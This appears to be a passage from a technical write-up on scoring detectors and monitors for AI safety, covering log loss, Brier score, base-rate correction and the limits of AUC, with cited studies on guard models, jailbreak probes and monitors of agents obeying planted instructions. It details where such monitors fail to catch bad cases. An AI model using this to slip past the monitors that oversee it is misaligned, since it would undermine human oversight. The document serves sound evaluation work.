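| Stated confidence | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.347 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | 0.516 | 0.108 |
| 0.999999 | 1.520 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 (coin flip) | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The detector makes the same decisions in the first three rows. One error adds at most 1 to the total Brier penalty, so overconfidence can't push this detector's Brier score above its error rate of 0.11. Log loss has no upper limit, and once the stated confidence passes about 0.998, the detector scores worse on it than a coin flip. All of the increase comes from miscalibration, so the developer can remove it by recalibrating.

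Whether the larger penalty is fair depends on how the operator uses the scores. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 misses an attack whether it scored 0.01 or 0.000001. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm flags everything above about 0.001, and would catch the attack if it scored 0.01 but not if it scored 0.000001.

Log loss also depends on the direction of an error, while the Brier score does not. Suppose an item's true risk is 1%. Estimates of 2% and 0% are both off by one percentage point and have the same expected Brier score, but the first adds 0.003 to the expected log loss, while the second makes it infinite. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that whenever two forecasts miss by equal amounts in opposite directions, the less informative one gets the better log score. That preference seems right for rare attacks, because an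 operator who relies on a score of zero would never check the item.

Guard models, which label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, can rank items well but assign them poor probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared several guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard ranked items best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1 out of 100, against 92.7 for LLaDA-Guard. But it did worse than LLaDA-Guard on the Brier score and log loss, and made far more errors at a confidence above 90%. Recalibration might close much of that gap, since Qwen3Guard already ranks items better.

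Recalibration would do less for the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and no remapping can separate items that share a score. Capping its false-alarm rate at 1% reduced its detection rate by about 90%. A guard that gave only a label, without reasoning, had usable scores, and fitting a single temperature cut its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

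*UniGuard* (2026) tackles overconfidence during training instead. It shows the guard the same case in several formats and averages the probability the guard gives to the correct label. It penalizes confidence above that average more than confidence below it, because a human can review cases where the guard's confidence is low.

### Clipping

Clipping moves any output outside a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 to the nearest end of that range. The TrojAI teams used it to limit their log loss. Clipping the 89%-accurate detector's confidence from 0.999999 to 0.99 cuts its log loss from 1.52 to 0.516 without retraining.

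A clipping limit is justified when it matches the detector's accuracy on the items it would score above that limit. If the detector is wrong about a share $e$ of those items, the best single probability for them is $1-e$, by the proof above. A limit of 0.99 is therefore justified if the detector is wrong about 1% of them, and the justified limit for the 89% detector is 0.89. A limit can also be too low. If the detector is wrong about one in 10,000 of its most confident items, capping their probabilities at 0.99 raises the log loss on them from 0.001 to 0.0105.

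A small test set is a good reason to clip predicted probabilities. A detector that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 300 items right in a 300-item test, so a perfect score on that test doesn't justify stating a probability of 0.999.

The lower limit needs more care when bad items are rare. In the earlier example with 100 bad transcripts among 100,000, detector B had calibrated scores of 0.0094 and 0.000056. Clipping at 0.01 turns both into 0.01, so the scores no longer carry any information about which transcripts are bad. Total log loss rises from 592 to 1,465, well above the 791 from scoring every transcript at the base rate.

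Rounding the output probabilities can do the same damage. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text, on police crash reports from Texas. Jev's probabilities came in steps of 0.01 and were never zero in 2.4 million answers, so its average score could not fall below 0.01. A calibrated detector's average score must equal the base rate, so Jev could not be calibrated for any event rarer than 1%, however well it ranked the reports.

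Clipping also creates ties at the limits. Developers should keep the original scores for ranking items and setting thresholds.

### Mislabelled test items

A detector that is confident and right gets a very large log loss on an item with the wrong label. Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and a perfect detector always assigns its answers a probability of 0.999999. Its loss is 13.8 on each mislabelled item, so its average log loss is 0.138. A second detector is right about 98% of the items and always assigns its answers a probability of 0.97. If its errors are independent of the labelling errors, its average log loss is 0.133, which is better than the perfect detector's. The perfect detector still has the better Brier score, at 0.010 compared with 0.029.

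Clipping at 0.99 would again give the perfect detector the best score, with a log loss of 0.056. The clipped probabilities are accurate for the labels, 1% of which are wrong, but too cautious for the items themselves.

Labels in safety benchmarks can be wrong far more than 1% of the time. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of AI failure, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The labels came from fixed rules or LLM judges. A separate test used replies to harmful requests that had also been labelled by people. Jev and the automatic judge disagreed 116 times, and the human labels matched Jev's in 49% of those cases.

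One of the 44 benchmarks tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in its input. Its official label records whether the model did the hidden task correctly, which it did in 211 of 300 replies. Guo and colleagues counted 293 replies that attempted the hidden task, so at least 82 labels are wrong for detecting obedience to hidden instructions. A detector that made no mistakes and gave 0.99 to every obedient reply would still have a log loss of at least 1.26 against the official labels.

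Organisers can start by rechecking the labels of the items that add most to the best detectors' log loss. The recheckers should not see the detectors' scores, and they should also recheck a random sample, or the corrections will favour the detectors used to choose the items. Rafe and Das had at least two people label each item and dropped those on which the labellers disagreed or were unsure. That removes many wrong labels, but the results then apply only to items that people find clear.

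### Why rare bad items hide useful detectors

The split above also puts a limit on how far a detector with only low scores, such as detector B, can improve the Brier score. For a calibrated detector, the improvement over stating the base rate $\pi$ is the variance of its scores. If no score is higher than $m$, the average squared score is at most $m\pi$, so the variance is at most $\pi(m-\pi)$. The base-rate forecast has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the relative improvement is at most

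$$\frac{m-\pi}{1-\pi}<m.$$

A calibrated detector whose highest score is 1% can therefore never improve the Brier score by more than 1%, however many attacks it finds. Log loss responds to ratios. A flag from B raises a transcript's risk from 0.1% to 0.94%, a tiny difference but a ninefold increase, and B improves log loss by 25%.

Log loss still ranked B behind detector A. An organiser who knows the losses from misclassification can build them into the rule. *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification* (Parry, 2016) develops a family of proper rules for this purpose and shows how to construct one for any stated loss. Parry argues that these rules balance the needs of organisers and competitors in a competition. Developers can also use them for training.

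The simplest cost-based rule is regret at a single cost setting, $c$. It is proper but not strictly proper, because every score on the same side of $c$ gets the same penalty. An organiser can add some log loss to give developers a reason to get every probability right. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the cost-based penalty totals 40 for A and 15 for B. Adding a tenth of the log loss brings the totals to 86 and 74, so B's is still lower.

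### Moving to a new base rate

A detector calibrated on a test set where half the items are bad will give probabilities that are far too high in deployment, where bad items are rare. On a balanced set, a calibrated version of detector A would give 0.998 to the transcripts it flags and 0.286 to the rest. In traffic with one bad transcript per 1,000, the correct figures are 0.375 and 0.0004. An operator with a cost ratio of 100, who flags anything above about 1%, would flag everything, because both uncorrected scores exceed that threshold. The uncorrected scores would also have a log loss more than 40 times that of always predicting the base rate.

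Bayes' rule gives the correction. If $p$ is calibrated at a base rate of $\pi$, the probability at a new base rate $\pi'$ is

$$p'=\frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}+(1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}.$$

Adjusting a probability $p$ for a new base rate means multiplying its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. If the share of bad items falls from half to one in 1,000, this divides the odds by 999.

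| Probability on a balanced set | Probability at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

Some detectors assume a balanced base rate. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Lek and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An operator with a different base rate can apply the formula with $\pi=0.5$.

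The correction assumes that only the proportion of bad to harmless items has changed, and that the items in each class still resemble those in the test set. The second assumption is often false for real traffic.

### Calibration that does not carry over

Jev's developer, TypeSafe, trained it by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, so about 70% of the decisions it gives a probability of 70% should be right. Guo and colleagues found that this held for all the benchmarks together, with an ECE of 0.047, but not for each one separately, where the median ECE was 0.168. Some of that is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated detector would have had an ECE of about 0.074 on test sets this small, but Jev's ECE was higher than chance would explain on 24 of the 31 benchmarks in this comparison.

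Jev ranked items well, with a median AUC of 0.886. Its main problem was that its average probability was typically about 12 percentage points away from the true base rate of bad items. On the social bias benchmarks, the average was 35%, when about 90% of the items were bad. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the pooled figure, so a buyer who saw only that figure would expect the probabilities to be more accurate than they were.

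Guo and colleagues also tried to estimate each benchmark's base rate from Jev's scores alone, by repeatedly correcting and averaging them. This lowered the median F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the starting point. Choosing the threshold from ten labelled items raised the median F1 to 0.793, but on the benchmarks with validated labels it lowered F1 by 0.025. Also, in traffic with one bad item per 1,000, ten random items would almost never include a bad one.

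Recalibration works better with more labels. On the crash reports, Rafe and Das used the 2,416 human labels to cut Jev's calibration error by a factor of 3.3. They also tested two general-purpose LLMs and found that one was calibrated without recalibration, so special training for calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient.

A detector can also lose its calibration when the model underneath it changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for a text. They then perturbed the test comments' embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched only that number would have seen little wrong. The classifier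 made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The reported share of comments that were both wrong and confidently scored, 38.4%, doesn't quite fit the other figures, since 72% of the errors would be about 35% of all comments. The disturbance was also artificial. Sahoo and colleagues describe a drift of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but by their formula for random noise, that much noise in each of 896 coordinates would rotate an embedding by about 30 degrees. Real updates may do less damage, or damage of another kind. Either way, it makes sense to test the detector on fresh labelled items after every model update. Recalibration alone would not have fixed this classifier, because it could no longer tell the two classes apart, and the best calibrated score it could give was 50% for every comment.

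### When probabilities are needed and when ranks are enough

Operators need calibrated probabilities to combine detectors. Suppose the base rate is 1% and two calibrated detectors each give a transcript a 10% chance of being bad. If their scores are independent among bad transcripts and among harmless ones, the combined odds are the product of the two odds divided by the base-rate odds, which gives a probability of 55%. Averaging the two probabilities would give 10%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that averaging calibrated models generally produces an uncalibrated one. If the detectors make the same mistakes, the combined probability should be below 55%, so developers should recalibrate the combined score on labelled items.

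Probabilities also help when the threshold will change. If a miss goes from being 100 times as bad as a false alarm to 1,000 times as bad, an operator with calibrated scores can immediately lower the threshold from about 1% to 0.1%. With ranks alone, the operator has to find the new threshold from labelled data.

Triage by expected harm also requires calibrated probabilities. A 5% chance of a stolen model may deserve attention before an 80% chance of a rude reply, but comparing the two means multiplying each probability by the harm involved. Rafe and Das point out that calibrated scores also help an office plan staff time, because it can work out how many flagged records people must read to keep errors among the accepted flags below a chosen limit.

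Ranks are enough when reviewers read a fixed number of items and all misses do similar harm, or when the operator sets the threshold from a sample of harmless traffic to meet a fixed false-alarm rate. Deciding which cases to send to a human may not require calibration either. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5, the median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, although the probabilities were miscalibrated on most benchmarks.

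## Scoring the ranking: the area under the ROC curve

AUC depends only on how a detector ranks items, so an organiser can compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold or estimated the base rate. But operators eventually need a threshold, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that a usable one exists.

### What AUC leaves out

Because the scale of the scores doesn't matter, an organiser can use AUC to compare a probe that outputs probabilities with a transcript monitor that gives ratings from 1 to 10. But AUC can't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability.

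The base rate doesn't affect AUC either. Suppose we replace each harmless prompt in the ten-prompt set with 100 copies. There are now 2,400 pairs, of which 2,000 are in the right order, so AUC is still 0.833. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the one false alarm becomes 100, and only three of the 103 flagged prompts are attacks.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average, but they are the only ones many operators can tolerate. Suppose one detector catches no bad items until it has flagged 1% of harmless items, then catches all of them. Its AUC is 0.99. A second detector catches 60% of bad items without a false alarm and ranks the rest at random, which gives it an AUC of 0.80. An operator limited to false alarms on 0.5% of harmless traffic needs the second detector, because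 at that rate it catches about 60% of bad items and the first catches none.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found this problem in detectors that look inside an LLM for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. They tested four detectors on four LLMs and twelve families of jailbreak. Some detectors had a high AUC on a family but caught few of its prompts at a strict false-alarm limit.

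They also found that a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt could produce a different false-alarm rate on another. When they set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the LLM. AUC doesn't measure this problem because it doesn't use a threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend AUC only as a supplement to detection rates at low false-alarm rates.

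### Hand's objection

If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector is better at every false-alarm rate and has the higher AUC. But curves often cross. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison on ten datasets in which one classifier dominated the others on only one. When curves cross, AUC weighs a loss on one part of the curve against a gain on another, and Hand asked what misclassification costs that weighting implies.

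The answer uses regret, $R(c)$, where a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. Suppose a detector is calibrated and its operator always uses the best threshold, $c$. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the distributions of its scores on bad and harmless items, and $f$ the distribution on all items. Calibration means that a share $c$ of the items with score $c$ are bad, so $c f(c)=\pi f_1(c)$ and $(1-c)f(c)=(1-\pi)f_0(c)$. Averaging regret with $f$ as the weight gives

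$$\int_0^1 R(c)f(c)\,dc=\pi(1-\pi)\left[\int_0^1 f_1(c)\,FA(c)\,dc+\int_0^1 f_0(c)\,M(c)\,dc\right]=2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}),$$

where $FA(c)$ and $M(c)$ are the false-alarm and miss rates at threshold $c$. Each integral in the brackets is the chance that a random harmless item outranks a random bad one, which is $1-\text{AUC}$.

AUC is therefore an average of regret, like the Brier score and log loss. Those two use the same weights for every detector, but AUC uses the detector's own distribution of scores as the weight. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, AUC puts almost all of detector A's weight on a cost ratio of about 2,500. For detector B, it puts 90% of the weight on a ratio of about 18,000 and the remaining 10% on a ratio of about 105.

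Hand considers this incoherent, because how bad a miss is depends on the problem, not on which detector someone uses. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. In one of his examples, two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.75. For one, about 70% of the weight falls on the case where the two kinds of error are equally bad, and for the other, none does.

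His alternative, the H measure, averages regret with a fixed weight, by default $6c(1-c)$, and measures how far the detector improves on a useless one. It can rank models in the opposite order from AUC. On data about bank customers, the model with the lower AUC (0.567 versus 0.591) had the higher H value (0.038 versus 0.035).

The default is a poor fit for safety monitors, though, because it gives cost ratios above 99 only 0.03% of the weight, compared with 1% in the Brier score. A later version of the H measure puts the peak of the weight at the base rate, but when one item in 1,000 is bad, it still gives those ratios only about 2% of the weight. An organiser who agrees with Hand's argument should choose a weight that suits the problem, as Hand also recommends when someone knows enough to do so.

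### The reply: flagging by share

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) accepts Hand's algebra but rejects his assumption that operators always use the best threshold. Operators may not know which threshold is best, and it may change from one dataset to the next.

They instead suppose that the operator picks an item at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all values of $c$ are equally likely, the two errors cost the same on average, so what matters is the expected share of items the detector gets wrong. With probability $\pi$ the chosen item is bad. The detector then misses half of the bad items on average and flags a share $1-\text{AUC}$ of the harmless ones. If the chosen item is harmless, these two rates swap. The expected share of errors is

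$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})+\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}.$$

The second term is the same for every detector, so a higher AUC always means fewer expected errors, and the weights no longer depend on the detector. But the rule is a poor way to set a threshold, because when half of the items are bad, even a perfect ranking leads to errors on a quarter of all items on average.

Using a random item's score as the threshold amounts to flagging a random share of the items. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) extend this idea in *Threshold Choice Methods*, showing that each common metric corresponds to a way of setting the threshold. They compare a naive Bayes classifier, which has an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, with a decision tree, which has an AUC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. The table gives each model's expected loss when all values of $c$ are equally likely.

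| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At the operator's own $c$ | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| To flag a share of items that depends on $c$ | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

The naive Bayes classifier ranks items well but gives poor probabilities, so it is the better choice only for an operator who uses just the ranking. It also has the lowest cost in the table, as the last row shows.

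The rule in that row behaves strangely when bad items are rare. In the main version that Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri analyse, the share flagged equals the cost of a miss, $1-c$. An operator with a cost ratio of 99 would flag 99% of all traffic, even with one attack per 1,000 prompts. They also give a less extreme version that takes the base rate into account.

Hand shows that AUC does not measure cost consistently for operators who set the threshold according to their costs, while his critics show that it does for operators who choose what share of cases to flag, so the two results are compatible. Hand himself mentions a similar interpretation for screening programmes. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average detection rate is $\pi/2+(1-\pi)\text{AUC}$, or 70% for the ten-prompt set.

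Neither argument makes AUC suitable for a monitor whose reviewers can read between 0.1% and 1% of transcripts. The second interpretation fits how they work, since they flag a set share of transcripts, but it gives equal weight to shares they will never use. They would learn more from the detection rate averaged over flagged shares between 0.1% and 1%.

### Averaging AUC over datasets

Test suites often contain several datasets, and the usual summary is the mean of the per-dataset AUCs. This mean never compares scores from different datasets. Suppose two detectors score ten prompts, five from a coding tool and five from a chat service.

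| | Coding, bad | Coding, harmless | Chat, bad | Chat, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Detector Y | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |

X ranks both datasets perfectly, so its mean AUC is 1. Y puts one pair of coding prompts in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.833 on coding and 1 on chat, with a mean of 0.917. But X gives harmless coding prompts higher scores than chat attacks. With a single threshold for both datasets, X can catch all four attacks only by flagging three of the six harmless prompts, while Y can catch them all by flagging one.

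Pooled AUC, which puts all ten prompts into one ranking, is 0.75 for X (18 of 24 pairs ranked correctly) and 0.958 for Y (23 of 24). An organiser who ranked the detectors by mean AUC would choose X. That would be right if the operator knew where each prompt came from and could set a separate threshold for each source, but Y would be much better with a single threshold.

Real detectors behave like X to varying degrees. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that the same probes were much better calibrated on some datasets than on others. Jev, the commercial model in the previous section, ranked items well within most benchmarks, but its probabilities were too high on some and too low on others.

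*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives an extreme case where each "dataset" is two requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. Five probes had AUCs of at least 0.996 on broad test data. On 70 matched pairs, the probes ranked the harmful request above its partner 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the probe. This percentage is the mean of 70 AUCs, each computed on a single pair. The pooled AUC, which compares every harmful request with every legitimate one, was only 0.70 to 0.86.

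The thresholds did worse than either figure suggests. Schwarz had set them on broad data to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On the matched pairs they still caught at least 94%, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests.

### Pooling has the opposite fault

A detector can have a high pooled AUC just because its scores differ between datasets. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. A predictor that scores every run with its task's failure rate, using no information from the run itself, has a pooled AUC of 0.90. Its AUC within each task is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score.

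The same thing happens on full benchmarks. More than 99.93% of the pairs behind pooled AUC compared runs from different tasks or different agents, and a predictor given only each task's difficulty reached a pooled AUC of 0.945. Monitors given the early part of a run had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early would start to save computation at an AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A safety monitor could get a high pooled AUC in a similar way if most of the bad transcripts came from one kind of task.

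*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports the mean over datasets for this reason, and warns that pooling can reverse the order of two methods even when that order is the same on every dataset. The mean is safer when the datasets differ in base rate or difficulty, while pooling is safer when they have similar base rates and the operator will use one threshold everywhere.

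An organiser can avoid choosing between them by reporting the comparisons separately. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach for classifiers of toxic comments, which often gave higher scores to harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims. It uses three AUCs for each group. The first is calculated only on comments that mention the group, the second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and the third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't.

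For detector X, the AUC is 1 within coding, 1 within chat, 1 for coding attacks against harmless chat, and 0 for chat attacks against harmless coding prompts. The pooled figure of 0.75 is the mean of these four, since each covers six pairs. Different numbers of items would change the weights, so the pooled figure can change even if the detector does not. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found this fault in an earlier metric that mixed a group's comments in equal parts with comments from the full dataset. The metric changed with the proportion of toxic comments, even when the shift in the classifier's scores was the same. For an operator with one threshold, the lowest of the four AUCs is more useful than the pooled figure because it shows which harmless items are likely to score above which attacks.

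### High AUC with few detections

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) directly tests whether a high AUC leads to a useful alarm. In each of four settings, it compares a monitor that uses only visible information, such as the text, with a probe on the LLM's internal activations and with a combination of the two.

Gao fixed the thresholds on separate data, at levels that should keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then applied them to the test set. The table shows results for the combined monitor, with its actual false-alarm rate on the test set in brackets.

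| What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | AUC | Detection rate, 5% limit | Detection rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's message is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether an LLM will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in its data | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
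| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first two monitors had excellent AUCs but missed about a third of the positive cases at the 5% setting. Cautious thresholds caused some of these misses, since the false-alarm rates were well below 5%. For the high-stakes messages, Gao had only 69 harmless examples and had to put the threshold at the highest score among them. A less cautious threshold would have caught more, but in the refusal setting, removing the safety margin raised the probe's detection rate only from 72% to 75%, so most of the misses there came from the ranking itself.

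The refusal test set contained 969 requests, 207 of which also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor had an AUC of 0.943 and a detection rate of 71% at the 5% setting, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

In the third setting, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter LLM read data that contained a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each case up to ten times. The test set had 82 usable cases. The agent obeyed the instruction in at least one run in 38 of them, and did not obey it in at least one run in 75.

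One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.922 on single attempts. It detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so both thresholds were too high for this test set.

Comparing the AUC of 0.922 with the detection rate of zero is somewhat unfair, and Gao warns against pairing them. The AUC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, using a threshold that limits false alarms across all of a case's attempts. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless attempt with 5% probability, independently of the others, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of cases with ten harmless attempts. Keeping false alarms below 5% of cases therefore requires a much stricter threshold. With only 38 cases, a result of zero is also compatible with a true detection rate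 of up to about 9%.

The other monitors in this setting had AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.80 when Gao measured them by case, which better reflect their poor results. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught one or two of the 38 bad cases. With thresholds set for 10%, they caught 20 to 22, but their actual false-alarm rates were 19% to 20%. Chance alone would rarely produce so many false alarms, so the test cases probably differed from those Gao used to set the thresholds. In the fourth setting, the AUC was 0.871, but 23 harmless cases were too few to set a threshold.

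AUC can also make a useful improvement look trivial. On high-stakes messages, adding the probe to the text-based monitor raised AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but at the 5% setting it raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 15 to 43 percentage points).

A monitor can become more useful while its AUC falls. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected by AUC would have rejected the retrained monitor, although it did better at the 10% setting. This evidence is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A separate version aimed at 5% also lowered the detection rate at that setting from 72% to 57%.

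These results show that an AUC above 0.9 is compatible with very different detection rates, and a few examples are enough to show this. They don't show how often activation probes fail, because the two agent studies used one layer of one small LLM, the planted instructions came from one type of attack, and there were only 38 bad cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. Gao also didn't measure the burden of reviewing or blocking.

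### Partial AUC

A natural fix is to measure the area only where the operator might work. If $D(u)$ is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of $u$, the partial AUC up to a limit $\alpha$ is

$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}D(u)\,du.$$

The partial AUC is the average detection rate for false-alarm rates between 0 and $\alpha$. In the ten-prompt set, with $\alpha = 1/3$, the detection rate is 50% over the first half of the range and 75% over the second, so the partial AUC is 0.625.

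A random ranking gets $\alpha/2$ instead of 0.5. With the 20% limit that Storf and colleagues used for their transcript monitor, it would score 0.1, or 0.02 if researchers skip the division by $\alpha$. Readers therefore need to know the limit and the scale to interpret a published partial AUC.

The limit is hard to choose. If it is wide, most of the average still comes from false-alarm rates higher than the operator can accept. In a range of 0 to 20%, for example, rates below 1% get only a twentieth of the weight. If the limit is narrow, the result depends on very few harmless items. In a test set with 500 harmless items and a limit of 1%, only the five with the highest scores affect the result, and one mislabelled attack among them could lower it noticeably. Gao's results with retrained monitors also suggest that training for one limit may not help at another.

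Partial AUC keeps several of AUC's other faults. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold will perform the same on real traffic. Averaging it over datasets hides the same differences between them as averaging AUC does. Hand's objection also applies, since a fixed range of false-alarm rates corresponds to different cost ratios for different detectors. Partial AUC makes most sense when the operator limits false alarms directly, the exact limit is uncertain, and the test set has many harmless items.

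### The case for AUC

AUC uses every pair of bad and harmless items, which makes it fairly stable on small test sets. With 50 items of each kind and an AUC of 0.90, its standard error is about 0.03. A detection rate of 60% on the same 50 bad items has a standard error of 7 percentage points, even if the threshold is fixed in advance. Fifty harmless items are also too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

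A smaller standard error doesn't always make two detectors easier to tell apart, because the difference in their AUCs can be small too. Gao's high-stakes monitors differed by less than 0.02 in AUC but by 26 percentage points in detection rate. AUC is most helpful for separating detectors that rank examples well throughout from those that hardly work.

AUC also lets researchers compare results from test sets with different base rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when a trained agent meets unfamiliar conditions, uses AUC as its main threshold-free metric partly for this reason and partly because an uninformative detector scores 0.5. Such a detector has no fixed score on precision or F1.

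Comparing AUCs still requires comparable items. The AUC of Schwarz's probes fell from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86 because the harmless requests became harder, not because the base rate changed. An AUC can also be well above 0.5 when there is nothing to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* applied the labels from faulty runs to runs without any fault, and one detector still had an AUC of 0.812, presumably because its scores drifted upwards during a run and the labels marked the later steps. With comparisons matched for time, the same detector's overall AUC on the benchmark was 0.539.

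Early in research, there may be no operator, no traffic and no agreement on how bad a miss would be. AUC can still show whether a signal exists, and two researchers with the same scores will get the same number. Gao accepts AUC as evidence at this stage, as long as nobody presents it as proof of a working alarm.

A low AUC can also rule a detector out. Suppose it catches a share $d$ of bad items at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and ranks the remaining items no worse than chance. Its AUC must then be at least $(1+d-\alpha)/2$, so

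$$d\le 2\,\text{AUC}-1+\alpha.$$

With an AUC of 0.70, such a detector can catch at most 41% of bad items at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the operator needs to catch 80%, the developer can reject the detector without collecting the data to set a threshold.

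## Scoring at a threshold: fixed false-alarm rates, F1 and balanced accuracy

Thresholded metrics score only whether a detector flags each item. They differ mainly in how many false alarms count as much as one miss, and organisers often pick a metric without working out that number.

### The cost ratio behind each metric

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two LLM judges that check an AI model's replies for safety violations, using a test set of 1,000 replies, of which 83 were violations.

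| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

The sensitive judge has 16 fewer misses and 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

Accuracy counts the two errors equally, so it favours the cautious judge. When bad items are rare, it also favours any detector that rarely flags anything. Accuracy is still very common. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, cite a survey in which about 97% of published results for classifiers were error rates, which are one minus accuracy.

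Balanced accuracy divides the misses by 83 and the false alarms by 917, so one miss counts as much as 917/83, or about 11, false alarms. This is above the break-even ratio of four, so the sensitive judge scores higher. In general the ratio is $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the base rate in the test set. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes balanced accuracy as accuracy adjusted for the base rate, since it equals the accuracy on a test set reweighted to be half bad. With one bad item per 1,000, a miss counts as much as 999 false alarms, which favours detectors that flag readily.

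The ratio behind F1 is less obvious. Let $P$ be the number of bad items. The condition that F1 is at least some value $F$ can be rearranged as

$$(2-F)\,FN + F\cdot FP \;\le\; 2(1-F)\,P.$$

A miss therefore counts as much as $(2-F)/F$ false alarms. Both judges have an F1 of about 0.46, so for them a miss counts as much as about 3.3 false alarms. That is below four, so the cautious judge scores higher on F1.

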